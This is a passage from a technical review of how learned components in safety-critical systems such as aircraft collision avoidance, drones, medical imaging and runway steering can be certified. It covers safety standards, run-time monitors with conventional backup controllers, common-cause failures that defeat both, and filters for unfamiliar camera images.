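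ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, deals with AI in safety functions generally, including industrial ones. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can apply existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify the properties the component needs and use additional methods to achieve them.
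- **Class III:** no known methods are sufficient.

The last two classes differ in whether the developer can specify the properties the component needs and show that it has them, so the distinction depends on both specification and analysability. ISO and the IEC have been writing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. As Peleska and colleagues apply it, the developer identifies the hazards that autonomy creates, works out what they mean for the operational design domain, and shows how each step from sensing to braking contributes to the hazards and controls them. UL 4600 contains long checklists of points the argument should address, but Gleirscher and colleagues note that it sets no numerical targets for integrity levels. They had to take theirs from research on rail automation.

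None of these documents makes readable weights a condition for approving a learned component. They also leave it to the developer to decide how much evidence is enough, and an assessor may disagree.

### Why medical devices are easier

The United States already allows many opaque models in medicine. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and its public list passed 1,200 that July. Most of these devices help doctors read medical images.

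Manufacturers usually have to show that a new medical device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. For a model that reads scans, the main evidence is the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy ones it clears, measured on patients whose condition is known. The manufacturer may also compare doctors' accuracy with and without the device. A new kind of device can require a clinical trial. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

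Neither opacity nor the number of possible retinal photographs prevented approval. Specialists could establish the right answer for each patient, and the trial could recruit patients like those who would use the device. A few hundred patients are also enough to measure a detection rate of 87% to within several percentage points.

Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, whose developers had used AMLAS. Once the system was in use, it emerged that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. Such a result would have passed a test that checked only whether the diagnosis was right.

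The approach does not work for braking or flight control because the tolerable failure rates are much lower. IDx-DR misses about one in eight of the patients it should detect. That can be acceptable for a screening test if the alternative is often no test and a later examination may catch the disease, but it would not be acceptable for a car's only braking system to miss one pedestrian in eight. A clinical trial is also far too small to demonstrate such low failure rates.

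## Monitors and backup systems that limit a learned component

Thomas and Conrad rely on the surrounding system to make up for the weaknesses of a train's perception network. One way to do this is to put a monitor and a backup controller, both simple conventional software, around the learned component and certify them to the highest level. Engineers could then certify the network to a lower level, because its mistakes alone would no longer cause a catastrophe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as one school of thought on certifying advanced controllers that nobody can verify to current standards.

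The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits it to Sha, who published it in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

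### From normal control to backup

As an invented example, take a delivery drone that must not cross a boundary drawn on a map. The system has four parts:

1. **Normal controller.** A learned autopilot flies the drone at 20 metres a second and chooses its route.
2. **Monitor.** Ten times a second, a short program reads the drone's position and speed and works out whether the drone could still stop before the boundary.
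3. **Switch.** If the drone is about to pass the last point where it could stop, the switch disconnects the learned autopilot and connects the backup.
4. **Backup.** A conventional controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared and then hovers.

Braking from 20 metres a second takes 50 metres. Suppose detecting the danger and switching takes up to 0.3 seconds. The autopilot might be accelerating towards the boundary during that time, which adds about 12 metres. If the measured position can also be wrong by 4 metres, the monitor has to switch at least 66 metres from the boundary.

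This calculation doesn't use the autopilot's weights, so their opacity doesn't affect it. It also needs only a distance and a speed, no matter how many situations the autopilot could encounter.

### What the arrangement depends on

The monitor must detect danger and switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Engineers call the set of situations in which it can the recovery region. Switching much earlier is also safe, but makes the normal controller less useful. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which steers an aircraft away from the ground. To avoid interfering with the mission, it acts only after a pilot would normally have reacted. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but it does limit a human pilot, a controller whose internals nobody can read.

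The backup has to be safe in every situation where it might take over. Hovering is safe for a drone with enough battery power, but a car that brakes to a stop may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. Proving in advance that a backup is always safe can be difficult, so some designs check it during operation. They keep a recently calculated safe path and switch to it if the normal controller's next command would leave no safe path. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that run-time checks can keep a system safe even when the normal and backup controllers are both black boxes. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Such a design relies on the checks for safety instead of the backup,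 so the checks have to predict correctly how the aircraft will move.

The monitor and the learned component must also fail independently. If the drone's autopilot and monitor share a satellite receiver, a 100-metre error will give both the wrong position. *Certified Control* therefore requires the monitor to be isolated from the system it checks. Identical copies of a program do not protect against design faults, because every copy has the same faults. *GURU* reports that operators of digital control systems in nuclear power regard such shared faults as the main concern, and that the established defence is to use different designs. But different designs can still fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned about separately written programs.

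### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the failures, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is well within the aviation limit of about 10⁻⁵ for a major failure. But if one failure in 50 has a cause that also defeats the monitor, the rate is at least

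10⁻³ × 1/50 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is over the limit. Improving the monitor in other conditions would not help, because the shared cause would still produce 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

Separate tests of the two parts can easily miss this. In the invented figures below, low sun makes both the network and the monitor less reliable:

| Conditions | Share of operating time | Network failures per hour in these conditions | Share the monitor misses | Contribution to the combined rate, per hour |
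|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.06% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Over all conditions, the network fails about once in 1,000 hours. Testers who inserted faults at random times would find that the monitor misses about one fault in 1,000. Both measurements would be correct, but multiplying them would give a rate of undetected failures that is 20 times too low, because half of the network's failures happen in the 1% of the time when the monitor is least reliable.

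To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the monitor can miss no more than one network failure in a million. As with the train's six detectors, showing this from ordinary operation would take as long as testing any other component against the same target.

Testers can check a monitor of physical limits by creating the danger on purpose. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans a hypothetical flight test in which a network rejoins a formation while monitors enforce a boundary and prevent collisions. In some of the tests, a scripted controller replaces the network, so testers don't have to wait for the network to make a mistake. About 3,000 deliberate approaches to the boundary without a miss would be evidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000, at least under the conditions tested. Because the monitor is a simple program,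 engineers may also be able to prove it correct.

### What regulators accept so far

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* considers run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks. It names the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying such systems. Zheng and colleagues also recommend run-time enforcement when complete verification is infeasible, but only in addition to testing and proof.

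Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, as of 2025, EASA did not allow a learned component a lower level simply because it was part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not allow one for Collins's cruise-altitude network either. An applicant would therefore need to base the case for a lower level on what the monitor prevents. Even then, the monitor would have to keep the network's own level at C or below, because EASA was not accepting learned components at Levels A and B.

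### A network with the original table behind it

Designers can use the original table as the backup for the collision-avoidance networks. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the simplest case for certifying a learned component, because the right answers are already known.

Pagetti helped to develop the hybrid design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021). It works as follows:

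1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes, using the values in the table as the edges.
2. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table allows there.
3. Where the proof fails, the engineers keep that part of the table on the aircraft.
4. In flight, a check module looks up whether the current situation is in one of those boxes. If it is, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

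The team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Covering the full range of all five inputs would take about 37 billion boxes.

In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published a larger study of such designs, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, one for horizontal manoeuvres and one for vertical ones. Instead of proving agreement over boxes, they ran the networks at every point in the tables and stored the right advisory wherever a network was wrong. They also trained the networks on the entire tables, because the networks only had to memorise them. The study compares its results with those of the 2021 design (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

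| | 2021 design, two versions | 2026, horizontal | 2026, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between network and table | 95.4% and 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122 MB and 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 162 kB and 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The complete 2026 systems take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, so either would fit in a recent flight-management computer with 512 MB of memory. A version that used only tables would need at least 4 GiB. A poor network would be just as safe as a good one, but would need a longer list of exceptions.

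The guarantee covers only the points in the table. The system treats any situation between points as the nearest one, whereas the original system interpolates, so the two may give different advice there. The full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in the simplified horizontal version.

### Whether the network is needed

Much of the memory saving in the 2026 study comes from covering fewer situations than the 4 GiB table and not storing a score for every possible advisory. A plain list of the right advisories, without networks, would take even less memory. The horizontal system has 40 parts with 53,792 points each, or 2.15 million points in all, so at one byte per advisory its list would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. A similar list for the vertical system would take about 35 MiB instead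 of 223. The researchers estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the list could also shrink to about 17 MiB at half a byte per advisory.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress much larger tables without a neural network. A binary decision diagram works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. The team reduced five tables of 944 MB each to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB apiece and checked the resulting code against every entry. The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores, so they cannot handle encounters with several aircraft at once. The safety nets in the 2026 study also discard the scores, so they probably have the same limitation.

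Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the standard ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the correct table entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. An average over all situations would hide the lower agreement on turns, because most situations require no turn.

The strongest example of a network with an exact backup is therefore also one where engineers may not need the network. Agreement with the table also does not guarantee safety. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check the networks, and four of them fail in at least one of the original tables. Either the tables contain mistakes or the properties do not describe what the system should do, and engineers cannot use a monitor or a backup to determine which.

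### Cameras and unfamiliar images

A project on certifying machine learning by AVSI, an aerospace research group, left open the question of when a Simplex design, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler backup, cannot work. Perception is probably the clearest case. A pedestrian detector has no lookup table to fall back on, and a monitor that could detect when the network had missed a pedestrian would itself be a better pedestrian detector.

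Designers often filter out unfamiliar images instead, as in SMIRK. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical Level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera has its own filter and its own network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A flight-management system combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft.

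The safety assessment rates both incorrect steering and a complete loss of steering as catastrophic. A filter replaces a possibly wrong output with no output, so it helps only if another camera or a pilot can take over. If fog affects all three cameras, all three filters may reject their images at the same time.

An unfamiliar image is also not the same as an image the network gets wrong. Paul and colleagues report the errors of several versions of the network on simulated images, as an average squared error:

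| Training images | Error in the afternoon | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.7 | 15.7 |

A filter that rejected night images would prevent many bad estimates from the first network. The second network was trained on many night images, so a filter should accept them, but its error at night is about four times its error in the afternoon.

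Such filters are often learned components themselves, and they can wrongly accept or reject inputs. Luettig and colleagues' filter let an unfamiliar LED through, while SMIRK's rejected many correct detections of the construction worker. Even a low rate of false rejections can be a problem. At ten images a second, a filter that wrongly rejects one familiar image in 1,000 will do so 36 times an hour. The system could wait for several rejections in a row before reacting, but it would then respond more slowly to real danger.

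Detection rates are also hard to generalise because testers have to choose which unfamiliar images to use. A filter that catches 99% of snowy scenes may catch far fewer scenes with smoke, and nobody can list everything that was missing from the training data.

Designers can sometimes replace recognition with a physical measurement. A radar that makes the car brake for any solid object in its path needs no definition of a pedestrian. The architect in the Swedish survey had this kind of guard rail in mind. However, the radar may also make the car brake for a harmless metal drain cover. If engineers then add a neural network that processes camera images to prevent needless braking, as in SMIRK, safety again depends on recognising pedestrians.

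The obstacles that remain depend on what the monitor checks:

| What the monitor checks | Opacity | Size of the state space | Lack of a specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit, such as a boundary or a minimum distance | Avoided, because the check does not use the weights | Mostly avoided, because the check needs only a few measurements | Avoided for that limit, but not for the rest of the task |
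| Whether the network agrees with an exact table | Avoided, because engineers compare only the outputs | Remains, because engineers have to check every point or box | Avoided, as long as the table is right |
| Whether an image is unfamiliar | Moved to the filter, if the filter is learned | Moved to the choice of unfamiliar images for testing | Remains, because the network can be wrong about familiar images |
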